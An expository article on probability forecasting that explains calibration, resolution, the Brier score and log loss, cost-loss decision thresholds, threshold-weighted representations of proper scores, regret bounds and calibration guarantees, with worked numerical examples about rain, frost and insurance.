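# When good calibration and low log loss fail to produce good decisions

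## Forecasts, scores and payoffs

A probability forecast states how likely an event is as a number between 0 and 1, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower defaults within the year. A statistician judges such forecasts by collecting a few hundred, waiting for the outcomes and calculating a score. A farmer or lender who has to act on them looks at what the decisions earned or cost. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) uses "quality" for the match between forecasts and outcomes, and "value" for the benefit to people who use the forecasts to make decisions. The forecaster with higher quality is not always the more valuable one to follow.

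### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is calibrated when events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. A forecaster announces a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and an 80% chance on the other half. She is perfectly calibrated because it rains on 20% of the days with the lower forecast and 80% of the days with the higher one.

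A colleague who never looks at the sky but knows the base rate (the long-run frequency of rain, here 50%) forecasts 50% every day. It rains on half of those days, so he is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone tell whether today is likely to be wet. Bröcker (2008) points out in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the long-run frequency of any event is always a reliable forecast ("reliable" is the meteorologists' word for calibrated), though few people would call it informative.

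The colleague lacks resolution, which is how far a forecaster's probabilities separate cases that turn out differently. Resolution is harder to acquire than calibration. If a forecaster says 40% on days when it rains 20% of the time, and 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time, he is badly calibrated, but anyone with a record of his forecasts can correct them by reading his 40% as 20% and his 60% as 80%. If he says 50% every day, no relabelling can separate the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't. Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration afterwards, but cannot add resolution.

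### Two scores, and why honesty minimises them

A forecast gives an event probability $q$, and the outcome $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference $(q-y)^2$. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so it is $-\ln q$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it does not. Lower is better for both scores, which analysts average over many forecasts.

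The US Weather Bureau's Glenn Brier tried his score on ten rain forecasts. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, reported an average of 0.19 for the actual forecasts against 0.42 for a constant forecast of 30%. (His version counts the rain and no-rain probabilities separately, so his figures are double those from the formula above.)

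A confident mistake can raise log loss far more than the Brier score. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but log loss has no upper limit and is infinite when a forecaster gives probability zero to something that then happens.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that the expected score is best when the forecaster reports her true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when no other report does equally well. For log loss and a single yes-or-no event the proof is short. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is $p$ and announces $q$. By her own lights she expects a loss of

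$$\ell(q) = -p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q), \qquad\text{with slope}\qquad \ell'(q)=\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}.$$

The slope is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when $q$ is above it, so the expected loss falls as the announcement moves toward $p$, and its only minimum is at $q=p$. If her belief is 70%, her expected loss is 0.611 when she announces 70%, 0.693 when she announces 50%, and 0.765 when she announces 90%.

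Under some plausible scores, forecasters do best by misreporting their beliefs. Cosma Shalizi's teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the absolute error $|q-y|$ as an example. Its expected value is linear in $q$, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% minimizes it by announcing 100%.

If $p$ stands for the true probability instead of a belief, the same algebra gives the price of being wrong. The excess log loss, over and above what the true probabilities would have scored, is

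$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from truth to forecast, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero only when $q=p$. The Brier equivalent is simply $(q-p)^2$. "True probability" here means the chance given everything the forecaster could have known at the time, and not the 0 or 1 that hindsight supplies.

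These two expressions weigh errors differently. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that the Brier penalty for a small error is the same whatever the true probability, while the log-loss penalty is proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$. The same small error therefore adds nearly thirteen times as much log loss near 2% as near 50%. The logarithm also links log loss to the growth of a gambler's bankroll under the Kelly criterion, a staking rule discussed below.

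### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 Murphy showed that the average Brier score is a sum of parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a quick derivation. Group the forecasts by the probability announced. Let $w_k$ be the share of forecasts in group $k$, $q_k$ the probability announced, $o_k$ the frequency with which the event then happened, and $\bar o$ the base rate. Then

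$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(q_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}.$$

Siegert derives the three terms by comparing the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts. The calibration error is the drop in the score when the original forecasts are recalibrated by replacing each $q_k$ with the observed frequency $o_k$. The resolution is the difference between the scores of the recalibrated forecasts and a constant base-rate forecast. The uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast, which depends on the weather and not on the forecaster.

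For the three rain forecasters the uncertainty is 0.25, and the parts come out as follows.

| Forecaster announces | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or 80% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 40% or 60% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.592 |

The miscalibrated forecaster beats the perfectly calibrated base-rate forecaster on both scores. Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score decomposes in the same way; for log loss, Kullback–Leibler divergences replace the squared differences. Low log loss is therefore stronger evidence of skill than calibration is, because on any given set of events it also requires resolution.

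### Acting on a forecast

A decision problem has a set of actions, a set of possible outcomes and a payoff for each combination of action and outcome. The best response to a forecast is the action that would have the highest expected payoff if the forecast probabilities were true. Regret is the payoff lost by acting on the forecast instead of taking the action that is best under the true probabilities.

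In the rain example of Bairaktari and colleagues, a person gets a payoff of 1 for carrying an umbrella on a wet day or leaving it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. Someone who takes the umbrella whenever the 20%-or-80% forecaster puts the chance of rain above 50% averages 0.80 a day. Someone who follows the base-rate forecaster averages 0.50 whether or not they take the umbrella, a regret of 0.30 a day, even though that forecaster has no calibration error. Someone who follows the 40%-or-60% forecaster still averages 0.80, because that forecaster's errors never move a forecast across 50%.

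The probability at which the best action changes is rarely 50%. Meteorologists have long used a simple model called the cost-loss decision, which Richardson sets out in full in *Predictability and economic value*. A user can pay $C$ to protect against a damaging event. A user who does not protect loses $L$ if the event happens and nothing if it does not.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
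|---|---|---|
| Protect | $C$ | $C$ |
| Do not protect | $L$ | 0 |

Protecting costs $C$ for certain, while not protecting costs $qL$ on average when the event has probability $q$. Protecting is cheaper on average when $C<qL$, that is, when $q>C/L$. This user's decision threshold is therefore $C/L$, the probability at which he switches actions.

Take an orchard owner who can protect blossom from frost for 5 units and stands to lose 100, so that the threshold is 5%. On a night when the true chance of frost is 20%, a forecast of 80% is a gross error and costs her nothing, since she would protect in either case. A forecast of 4% on the same night leads her to do nothing, at an expected loss of 20 instead of 5. In general a forecast on the wrong side of the threshold costs $|pL-C|$ in regret, with $p$ the true probability, and a forecast on the right side costs zero however far off it is. (*A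 scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) measures regret from a perfect forecast instead, so that a missed event costs $L-C$. This shifts every forecaster's total by an amount that depends only on what happened, and leaves their order alone.)

Real thresholds tend to be low. Richardson collects estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. The cost-loss model is still routinely used with AI weather systems. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a system for medium-range forecasts, uses the model because the Brier score does not account for the decision rule people will apply to the probabilities. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) applies it to forecasts of extreme rain up to six hours ahead.

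### Ranking imperfect forecasters

A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has zero excess log loss. Choosing the action with the highest expected payoff under those probabilities also gives zero regret in every decision problem, provided the action does not change the probabilities. But every real forecaster is imperfect, and of two imperfect forecasters, the one with the better score can lead to lower payoffs.

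Suppose mild, clear and freezing nights are equally common at the orchard, with true frost chances of 2%, 20% and 80%. Two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but each confuses two kinds of night. Forecaster A cannot tell mild nights from clear ones, so she announces their average, 11%, for both and 80% for freezing nights. Forecaster B cannot tell clear nights from freezing ones, so he announces 50% for both and 2% for mild nights.

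| | True probabilities | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild night | 2% | 11% | 2% |
| Clear night | 20% | 11% | 50% |
| Freezing night | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Log loss | 0.366 | 0.398 | 0.495 |
| Brier score | 0.113 | 0.119 | 0.173 |
| Expense per night, threshold 5% | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Forecaster A does clearly better than B on both scores. But A's forecasts are worthless to the orchard owner because they are all above 5%, so she protects every night, just as she would if she knew only the base rate. B's forecasts let her skip the mild nights and are as useful to her as the truth. The reverse holds for a neighbour whose protection costs 60. A's forecasts give him all the information he needs, while B's never reach his threshold, so he never protects, just as he wouldn't if he knew only the base rate.

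Such reversals occur in real forecasts. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were well calibrated but had little resolution, while Trinity College Dublin's had more resolution but worse calibration. The Korean forecasts had the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193. Their log loss was the worst in the comparison, and infinite, because at least once they gave zero probability to what then happened. Decision makers with thresholds up to about 0.30 would have done better with the Dublin forecasts, and those with thresholds above 0.50 with the Korean ones. The American forecasts in the same comparison beat the Korean ones at every threshold, so which forecast is better does not always depend on the user's threshold.

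Richardson describes forecasts that were useful despite a poor score. The European weather centre's five-day forecasts of heavy rain, an event with a base rate of about 2%, had a Brier score only 6% lower than that of always forecasting the base rate. Yet the users who could benefit most, all of whom would act at low probabilities, could get around 60% of the savings that a perfect forecast would have given them.

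Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, stress that the true model scores best in the long run under every proper score, but that different proper scores rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. In 1950, Brier reported that one of the main complaints against forecast verification was that the best-scoring forecasts may not be the most useful. In 1993, Murphy cited studies in which the relation between forecast quality and value was nonlinear, and possibly not even monotonic unless one treats quality as having several dimensions. The remaining questions are how large the gap between score and usefulness can get, for which decisions, and under what conditions a good score rules it out.

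The answer matters for AI because developers train large language models to predict text and then have them choose actions. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that pretraining minimises log loss on the next token (a word or piece of a word). These models, which power chatbots and AI agents, are imperfect forecasters, so low log loss alone does not determine how well they choose.

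## Theory: a score averages over many decisions

The orchard owner and her neighbour ranked the same two forecasters in opposite orders because they act at different probability thresholds. In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish proved that a proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of users' losses across all possible thresholds, with a fixed weight on each. A second result shows that a forecaster's excess log loss limits how much any user with bounded payoffs can lose.

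### From a decision to a score and back

Any decision problem can be turned into a scoring rule by letting a user act on the forecast and charging the forecaster the user's loss. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, point out that the resulting score is always proper. Suppose the forecaster believes the distribution $P$ but announces $Q$, and write $a_Q$ for the action with the lowest expected loss under $Q$. By her own lights, the user's expected loss satisfies

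$$L(P,a_Q)\ \ge\ L(P,a_P),$$

because $a_P$ is the action with the lowest expected loss under $P$. She can do no better than announce $P$. The reverse is simpler still: a proper score is already a decision problem, in which the available actions are the probabilities one could announce.

Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) works through a small case. Alice loses 1 if she carries an umbrella in the rain and 2 if she carries it on a dry day. Without it, she loses 4 in the rain and nothing on a dry day. If she gives rain a probability $x$, her expected loss is $2-x$ with the umbrella and $4x$ without it, so she carries it when $x$ is above 2/5. She loses at least 1 in the rain whatever she does. Subtracting that unavoidable loss leaves a loss of 3 for getting wet and 2 for carrying the umbrella needlessly. Dividing each by their sum gives a score of 3/5 for a forecast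 of 2/5 or less on a wet day, 2/5 for a higher forecast on a dry day, and zero otherwise. This score is proper but not strictly proper. Forecasts of 41% and 99% always score the same because they lead Alice to the same action.

Every choice between two actions can be described by a threshold $c$ and a stake $W$. Acting needlessly loses $cW$, and failing to act when action was needed loses $(1-c)W$. In the cost-loss problem, $c$ is $C/L$ and $W$ is $L$.

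Leonard Savage found the general form of proper scores in 1971. The expected payoff of any one action is a straight line when plotted against the probability $p$ of the event. The best payoff available at each $p$ follows the upper edge of all these lines, which is a convex curve $\phi$. A user who trusts a forecast $q$ picks the line that touches the curve at $q$. If the true probability is $p$, her regret is the vertical gap at $p$ between the curve and that line:

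$$\phi(p)-\phi(q)-\phi'(q)(p-q).$$

Savage proved that, with some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event comes from such a curve. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that $\phi(p)=p^2$ produces the Brier score and $\phi(p)=p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ produces log loss. In both cases, the gap is the amount by which the forecast's score exceeds the score of the true probabilities. Alice's curve is two straight lines joined at 2/5, while the Brier and log loss curves bend everywhere, as if the user had a slightly different action for every probability.

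### Log loss and Brier as sums over thresholds

A curve that bends everywhere is the limit of curves with many small kinks, and each kink is a two-action decision with its own threshold. Set the stake to 1 and write $S_c(q,y)$ for the loss of a user with threshold $c$ who acts on the forecast $q$. It is $c$ if she acts and nothing happens, $1-c$ if she does not act and the event happens, and zero otherwise. Schervish's theorem states that every well-behaved proper score has the form

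$$S(q,y)=\int_0^1 S_c(q,y)\,w(c)\,dc$$

for some non-negative weights $w(c)$, and that every choice of weights gives a proper score. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill.

For log loss the weight is $1/(c(1-c))$, and the integral is easy to check. If the event happens, the users who lose are those with thresholds above $q$, since they did not act, and each loses $1-c$. If it does not happen, the users with thresholds below $q$ acted for nothing, and each loses $c$. The two totals are

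$$\int_q^1\frac{1-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc=-\ln q \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^q\frac{c}{c(1-c)}\,dc=-\ln(1-q).$$

With a constant weight of 2, the same integrals give $(1-q)^2$ and $q^2$, which is the Brier score. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss weights a 1% threshold about 25 times as heavily as a 50% threshold.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, confirmed the log-loss version numerically. In their simulation, a rule combines the probabilities given by two sources with independent evidence. Averaging the two probabilities was the wrong rule in this setting and produced an excess log loss of 0.0891 bits per round, or 0.062 in the natural-log units used here. The extra expense of users at every threshold, added up with the weights above, matched this figure to four decimal places. Users with a threshold of 50% had no extra expense,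 because averaging never moved a forecast across 50%, so all of it fell on users with lower or higher thresholds.

You can read the weights as a guess about who will use the forecasts and how much each of them has at stake. Levinstein describes a case where the Brier score is exactly right, in which someone will offer you a bet that pays $2 if the event happens, at a price drawn uniformly between $0 and $2. Log loss fits better when the important decisions depend on probabilities near 0 or 1, though not perfectly. It matters a great deal to someone buying insurance whether the chance of a house fire is 1% or 0.01%, but it makes no practical difference whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million, even though log loss puts its greatest weight on such extreme probabilities. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to log loss because it embodies a value judgement about tiny probabilities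 that he found unacceptable.

Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, stress that choosing a score means favouring some users over others. Their example is a storm forecast for a coastal town. A fisherman stays ashore if the chance of a storm is above 25%, since he could lose his boat. A restaurant owner sends staff home only if it is above 75%, since tourists fill the restaurants when the weather turns bad unexpectedly. Brier score, log loss and the other popular scores are all symmetric around 50%, so they give these two people equal weight. Elliott and colleagues see no general reason for this symmetry. They also construct asymmetric strictly proper scores, including one that gives each threshold $c$ a weight of $1/c$, which suits users who mostly fear missing the event. The choice of score matters most when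 the model is misspecified, because different scores then lead to different forecasts.

Some popular measures weight the thresholds in ways that are hard to justify. The area under the ROC curve, which is common in medicine, is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. David Hand showed that for calibrated forecasts this is also an average over thresholds, but the weights depend on the forecasts being evaluated, so comparing two forecasters this way means judging each by a different population of users. For medical tests, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) instead fixes how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative, which clinicians may know, and averages over how common the disease might be.

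### Two calibrated forecasters and a single user

For a user with one decision threshold, only one point in the integral matters. Suppose cases come in four equally common kinds, with true event rates of 1%, 19%, 30% and 70%. Forecasters A and B are both perfectly calibrated. A announces the true rates for the last two kinds but cannot tell the first two apart, so she announces their average, 10%, for both. B announces the true rates for the first two kinds but announces the average, 50%, for the last two.

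| | True probabilities | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Second kind | 19% | 10% | 19% |
| Third kind | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Fourth kind | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Log loss | 0.441 | 0.468 | 0.482 |
| Brier score | 0.146 | 0.150 | 0.166 |
| Expense per case, threshold 0.15 | 0.115L | 0.125L | 0.115L |

A has the better log loss and Brier score, but a user who protects when the chance of the event is above 15% does better with B. With A's forecasts, he leaves the first half of the cases unprotected, losing $0.10L$ on average in each, and pays $0.15L$ to protect each of the rest, for an average of $0.125L$ a case. With B's forecasts, he leaves only the 1% cases unprotected. He loses $0.01L$ on average in that quarter of the cases and pays $0.15L$ in each of the others, for an average of $0.115L$ a case, the same as if he knew the true probabilities.

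The theorem explains why A scores better. A's forecasts cause regret only for users with thresholds between 1% and 19%, and this regret peaks at $0.0225L$ per case for a threshold of 10%. B's forecasts cause regret for thresholds between 30% and 70%, with a peak of $0.05L$ per case at 50%. Each forecaster's regret forms a triangle when plotted against the threshold, and B's triangle is wider and taller. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, which makes B's total almost five times A's. Log loss gives extra weight to low thresholds, which reduces the ratio to about one and a half.

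A score with even more weight on low thresholds reverses the order of A and B. Under the asymmetric score of Elliott and colleagues, which weights threshold $c$ by $1/c$, A scores 0.025 above the true probabilities and B scores 0.021 above them.

In this example each forecaster wins in some cases and loses in others, and the user's threshold determines which cases count. On any single occasion, a yes-or-no forecast that gave more probability to what happened cannot have led to a worse choice. This is not always true with three or more outcomes. Pruss (2021), in *When truth makes you do less well*, imagines two gambles on a secret number that is 1, 2 or 3. The first pays $2, $1,100 and $1,000 for the three numbers, and the second pays $1, $1,000 and $1,100. Someone with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% prefers the first gamble, while someone with 70%, 10% and 20% prefers the second. If the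 number is 1, the second person has the lower log loss, 0.357 against 0.693, but wins $1 instead of $2. The choice depended mainly on how probable each person thought 2 was compared with 3, but log loss depends only on the probability given to the true number.

### When one forecaster is better for every user

If one forecaster's users have a lower average loss at every threshold, that forecaster ranks higher under any choice of weights. The usual way to check this is with a Murphy diagram, which plots each forecaster's average loss $S_c$ against the threshold. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) states that a forecaster whose curve is lower throughout is better under every proper score. The curves of A and B cross, so which one is better depends on the user.

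Calibrated forecasters can sometimes be ranked without considering any particular decision. Suppose one forecaster says 10% for a group of cases, and a colleague can divide the group into equal halves and correctly say 1% for one half and 19% for the other. The colleague's forecasts have the same average but are more spread out, which statisticians call a mean-preserving spread. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) uses this to define when one expert is more informative than another. Such a spread cannot lower any user's expected payoff, because when forecasts are calibrated, that payoff is the average height of her convex curve $\phi$ at the forecasts she receives, and a mean-preserving spread never lowers the average height of a convex curve.

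Conversely, if one calibrated forecaster is at least as good as another for every user, then her forecasts are a mean-preserving spread of the other's. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg proved this for yes-or-no events in 1983, and *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) extends it to forecasts of averages. A spread most often comes from extra information. A calibrated forecaster who uses everything her rival knows, and more, is at least as good for every user. In the example, this would be true of someone who could make both A's and B's distinctions. A and B each know something the other does not, so neither's forecasts are a spread of the other's, although A's have the larger variance.

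When neither forecaster dominates, *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) measures how much the choice between them could matter. Its measure, the informativeness gap, is the largest advantage that one calibrated forecaster has over another in any decision with bounded payoffs. The gap is zero exactly when the other forecaster is at least as good for every user. *U-Calibration* (2023) also uses a maximum over users instead of an average, and grades a sequence of forecasts by its worst regret under any bounded proper score.

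### How much regret a small excess allows

Excess log loss does put a ceiling on regret for every user whose payoffs are bounded. Let payoffs lie between 0 and 1, let $D$ be the excess log loss, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the true and forecast probabilities of any event. For a yes-or-no forecast, $\delta$ is simply $|p-q|$. Write $a^*$ for the truly best action, $\hat a$ for the action that looks best under the forecast, and $E_p$ and $E_q$ for expected payoffs $u$ under the true and forecast probabilities. Then

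$$\text{regret}=\big[E_p u(a^*)-E_q u(a^*)\big]+\big[E_q u(a^*)-E_q u(\hat a)\big]+\big[E_q u(\hat a)-E_p u(\hat a)\big].$$

The middle bracket is zero or negative because $\hat a$ is the best action under the forecast. Each of the other two is the difference between one action's expected payoffs under two sets of probabilities, which is at most $\delta$ when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Regret is therefore at most $2\delta$.

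Pinsker's inequality links $\delta$ to log loss. For a yes-or-no event, *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) derives it from the exact expression

$$D=\frac{(p-q)^2}{2r(1-r)},$$

where $r$ is some number between $p$ and $q$. Since $r(1-r)$ is never more than 1/4, $D$ is at least $2\delta^2$, and so $\delta$ is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Pinsker's inequality holds for any number of outcomes, and putting the two steps together gives

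$$\text{regret}\le 2\sqrt{D/2}=\sqrt{2D}.$$

*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proves the bound this way and shows that it also holds on average over many forecasts when $D$ is the average excess. So as a forecaster's excess shrinks to zero, its forecasts become as good as the true probabilities for every user with bounded payoffs.

The square root makes the guarantee weak in practice. Even an excess log loss of 0.005 allows a regret of $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 0.10, and that figure is attainable. Suppose a user wins 1 for correctly guessing whether an event will happen, the true probability is 55%, and the forecast is just under 50%. The excess log loss is 0.0050. The user guesses "no" and wins 45% of the time instead of 55%, a regret of 0.10. Halving the guaranteed maximum regret requires cutting the excess log loss to a quarter.

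Regret is usually far below the bound. For Forecaster A's excess of 0.027, the bound allows a regret of $0.23L$, about ten times the largest regret of any cost-loss user who relies on her forecasts. But a regret that is small compared with $L$ can still be large compared with what the user normally spends. If an event has a true probability of 3.55% and the forecast is just under 2%, the excess is again 0.005. A user with a 2% threshold does not protect, and on average loses $0.0155L$ more than protection would have cost. That difference is more than three quarters of the cost of protection.

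The bound grows in proportion to the range of payoffs, so it doesn't cap the loss when stakes have no limit. Suppose an insurer believes a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The insurer's excess log loss is only 0.0014. It sells a policy that pays $M$ for a premium of $0.0005M$, expecting to make $0.0004M$, but loses $0.0005M$ on average. The average loss is $500 on a million-dollar policy and $500,000 on a billion-dollar policy, although the log loss is the same in both cases.

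A second difficulty is that nobody observes the excess directly. Measured log loss is the excess plus the log loss of the true probabilities, which depends on how predictable the events are. A forecaster who gives the true probability of 50% for fair coin tosses scores 0.693 with no excess. Someone who always says 10% for events that happen 2% of the time scores 0.149, of which 0.051 is excess. Comparing two forecasters on the same cases cancels the log loss of the true probabilities, so the difference of 0.014 between A and B is a difference in excess, but it does not show how far either forecaster is from the true probabilities. An analyst who knew only that A's log loss was 0.468 could conclude that her excess was no more than 0.468, and the bound would allow a regret of 0.97 out of a possible 1.

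### Payoffs that depend on size

All these results assume that the payoff depends only on the outcome that was forecast. Taleb (2020) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that this is rarely true outside casinos, elections and similar bets. He describes a trader who confidently predicts that the market will go up, yet bets on a fall. The trader expects a rise to be likely but small and a fall to be unlikely but large. If the market has a 70% chance of rising 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%, it loses 2.3% on average.

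Taleb then examines how far off an estimate of expected loss can be when it is based only on a probability. The estimate multiplies the chance that a loss exceeds some high level $K$ by $K$, as if every such loss were exactly that size. For a thin-tailed quantity, such as one that follows a normal distribution, this is nearly right when $K$ is large, because losses far beyond $K$ are so rare. For a fat-tailed quantity, the chance of exceeding $K$ falls only as a power, $K^{-\alpha}$, and the true expected loss is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times the estimate, however high $K$ is. With $\alpha=1.16$, the value that corresponds to 20% of people owning 80% of the land, the factor is about 7.

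Probability and expected payoff can move in opposite directions. Taleb considers an asset with a lognormal price, a skewed distribution often used for share prices, and raises the uncertainty while holding the average price fixed. When his uncertainty parameter rises from 1 to 3, the chance that the price ends above its average falls from 31% to 7%. Yet the expected value of a contract that delivers the asset only in those cases rises from 69% to 93% of the average price. Similarly, most risky start-ups fail, but the rare successes can make up for the losses.

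In another of his examples, a fund earns $1-x^2$ each day, where $x$ is the size of that day's market move, and its managers predict that moves will average less than 1. In a week with five moves of 1 and two of 0, the fund gains 2. In a week with six moves of 0 and one of 5, it loses 18. The average move is 0.71 in both weeks, so the prediction is right both times.

These examples are a good reason not to rely on a yes-or-no forecast when the payoff depends on size, but they do not show that the scoring rule was at fault. The trader's boss would have lost money even with the exact probability of a rise, which has zero excess under every proper score. He needed a forecast of how far the market would move. Taleb accepts that yes-or-no forecasts are adequate for purely yes-or-no payoffs. He also says in a footnote that cross-entropy, which is log loss applied to the whole distribution of a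 quantity, in effect captures payoffs that depend on size.

The threshold argument also applies to forecasts of amounts, which have their own proper scores. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) shows that the squared error of such a forecast is proportional to regret averaged over all users, whose thresholds are amounts instead of probabilities. Squared error can be split so that one part covers only users who act at extreme values. For whole distributions, the main alternative to log loss is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will the amount be at most $x$?" The two scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) compares two bell-curve forecasts,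 one with twice the true variance and one with half of it. The wide forecast has the better log loss, but the narrow one has the better ranked probability score.

Part of Taleb's objection still holds when the forecast covers the whole distribution. If losses are fat-tailed and have no upper limit, the regret bound does not apply, and a forecast with a tiny excess log loss can be very wrong about the average loss. Suppose that insurance claims are never smaller than 1 and have a power-law tail with $\alpha=1.01$, while the forecast uses $\alpha=1.16$. The excess log loss is only 0.010, but the average claim is 7.25 under the forecast and 101 in truth. An insurer who charges 10 per claim would expect to make 2.75 on each one but would lose 91 on average.

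## Theory: what calibration guarantees to someone who acts on it

Applying the regret bound requires knowing the excess log loss, which nobody observes. Calibration is easier to check against a record of forecasts and outcomes. Perfect calibration guarantees that someone who treats the forecasts as true probabilities, and chooses the best action accordingly, cannot gain from any fixed rule that replaces one action with another.

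### No gain from swapping actions

Suppose a person looks back over a year of decisions and considers rules such as "leave the umbrella at home on every day I carried it". Her swap regret is the most that any such rule would have added to her average payoff:

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \text{average of }\big[U(\sigma(a),y)-U(a,y)\big],$$

where $a$ is the action she took, $y$ the outcome, $U$ her payoff and $\sigma$ a rule that assigns a replacement to each action.

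We can prove that calibration makes swap regret zero by considering one forecast at a time. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rained on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast. Any action's average payoff on those days therefore equals its expected payoff at a 20% chance of rain. The user took the action with the highest expected payoff, so no replacement would have had a higher average payoff on those days. The same reasoning applies to every other forecast. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed the converse in the 1990s, that forecasts are calibrated if no user has any swap regret, whatever her payoffs.

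*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee "no regrets" and pairs it with another, "no surprises", which means that the user's average loss equals what she would have calculated in advance from the forecasts.

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) points out that the proof guarantees something stronger than zero swap regret. Suppose a forecaster says 90% on 80 days, when it rains on 72 of them, and 70% on 20 days, when it rains on only 4. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% carries it on all 100 days and is right on 76. She would have been right on only 24 if she had never carried it, so she has no swap regret. But she would have been right on 88 if she had left it at home on just the 70% days. If the forecasts were calibrated, she could not do better by changing her action on the days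 with any single forecast.

### What the guarantee leaves out

All these rules depend only on the forecast or the action it led to. None of them would help someone whose calibrated forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day, although knowing which days are likely to be wet would help.

When a second forecaster is also available, Foster and Hart split a user's total regret into the regret from acting on the first forecaster's probabilities as stated and the value that the second forecaster's information would add. Calibration removes only the first of these. At the orchard, Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, but B's forecasts would save the owner another 1 unit a night, which recalibrating A's forecasts would not achieve. A calibrated bettor can lose money to a better-informed market for the same reason.

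In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that long-run calibration gives no grounds for preferring one coherent forecaster to another. Any coherent forecaster who keeps learning the outcomes is almost certain, by her own probabilities, that she will prove calibrated. He also thought that judging forecasters on short-run calibration would encourage them to misreport. If it has rained on all nine days when a forecaster said 70%, she can improve her record by saying 70% again on a day she is sure will be dry. She can also ignore her evidence about the day and forecast a base rate, which is easy to match.

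Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee long-run calibration if she randomises her forecasts. This works even if an opponent knows her method and picks each day's weather to spoil her record. Without randomising she would fail, since the opponent could make it dry whenever she gave rain more than a 50% chance and wet otherwise. So a long calibrated record does not prove that a forecaster knows anything about the events, although people who act on her forecasts still get what calibration guarantees.

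### Why the usual calibration error misjudges harm

No real forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so users need to know how much a given amount of miscalibration can worsen their decisions. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between the forecast and how often the event happens after that forecast.

The forecaster who always says 40% or 60% has an ECE of 0.20, yet people who follow his forecasts lose nothing on the umbrella decision. Other users do lose. Suppose someone can bet on rain, bet against it, or take a sure payment just above 0.60, and a winning bet pays 1. Under either forecast, the better bet appears to be worth 0.60, so she takes the sure payment every day. Betting on the outcome the forecast favors would have earned 0.80 a day on average, so she loses almost 0.20 a day. No user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could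 lose more than 0.20 a day on average through this forecaster's miscalibration.

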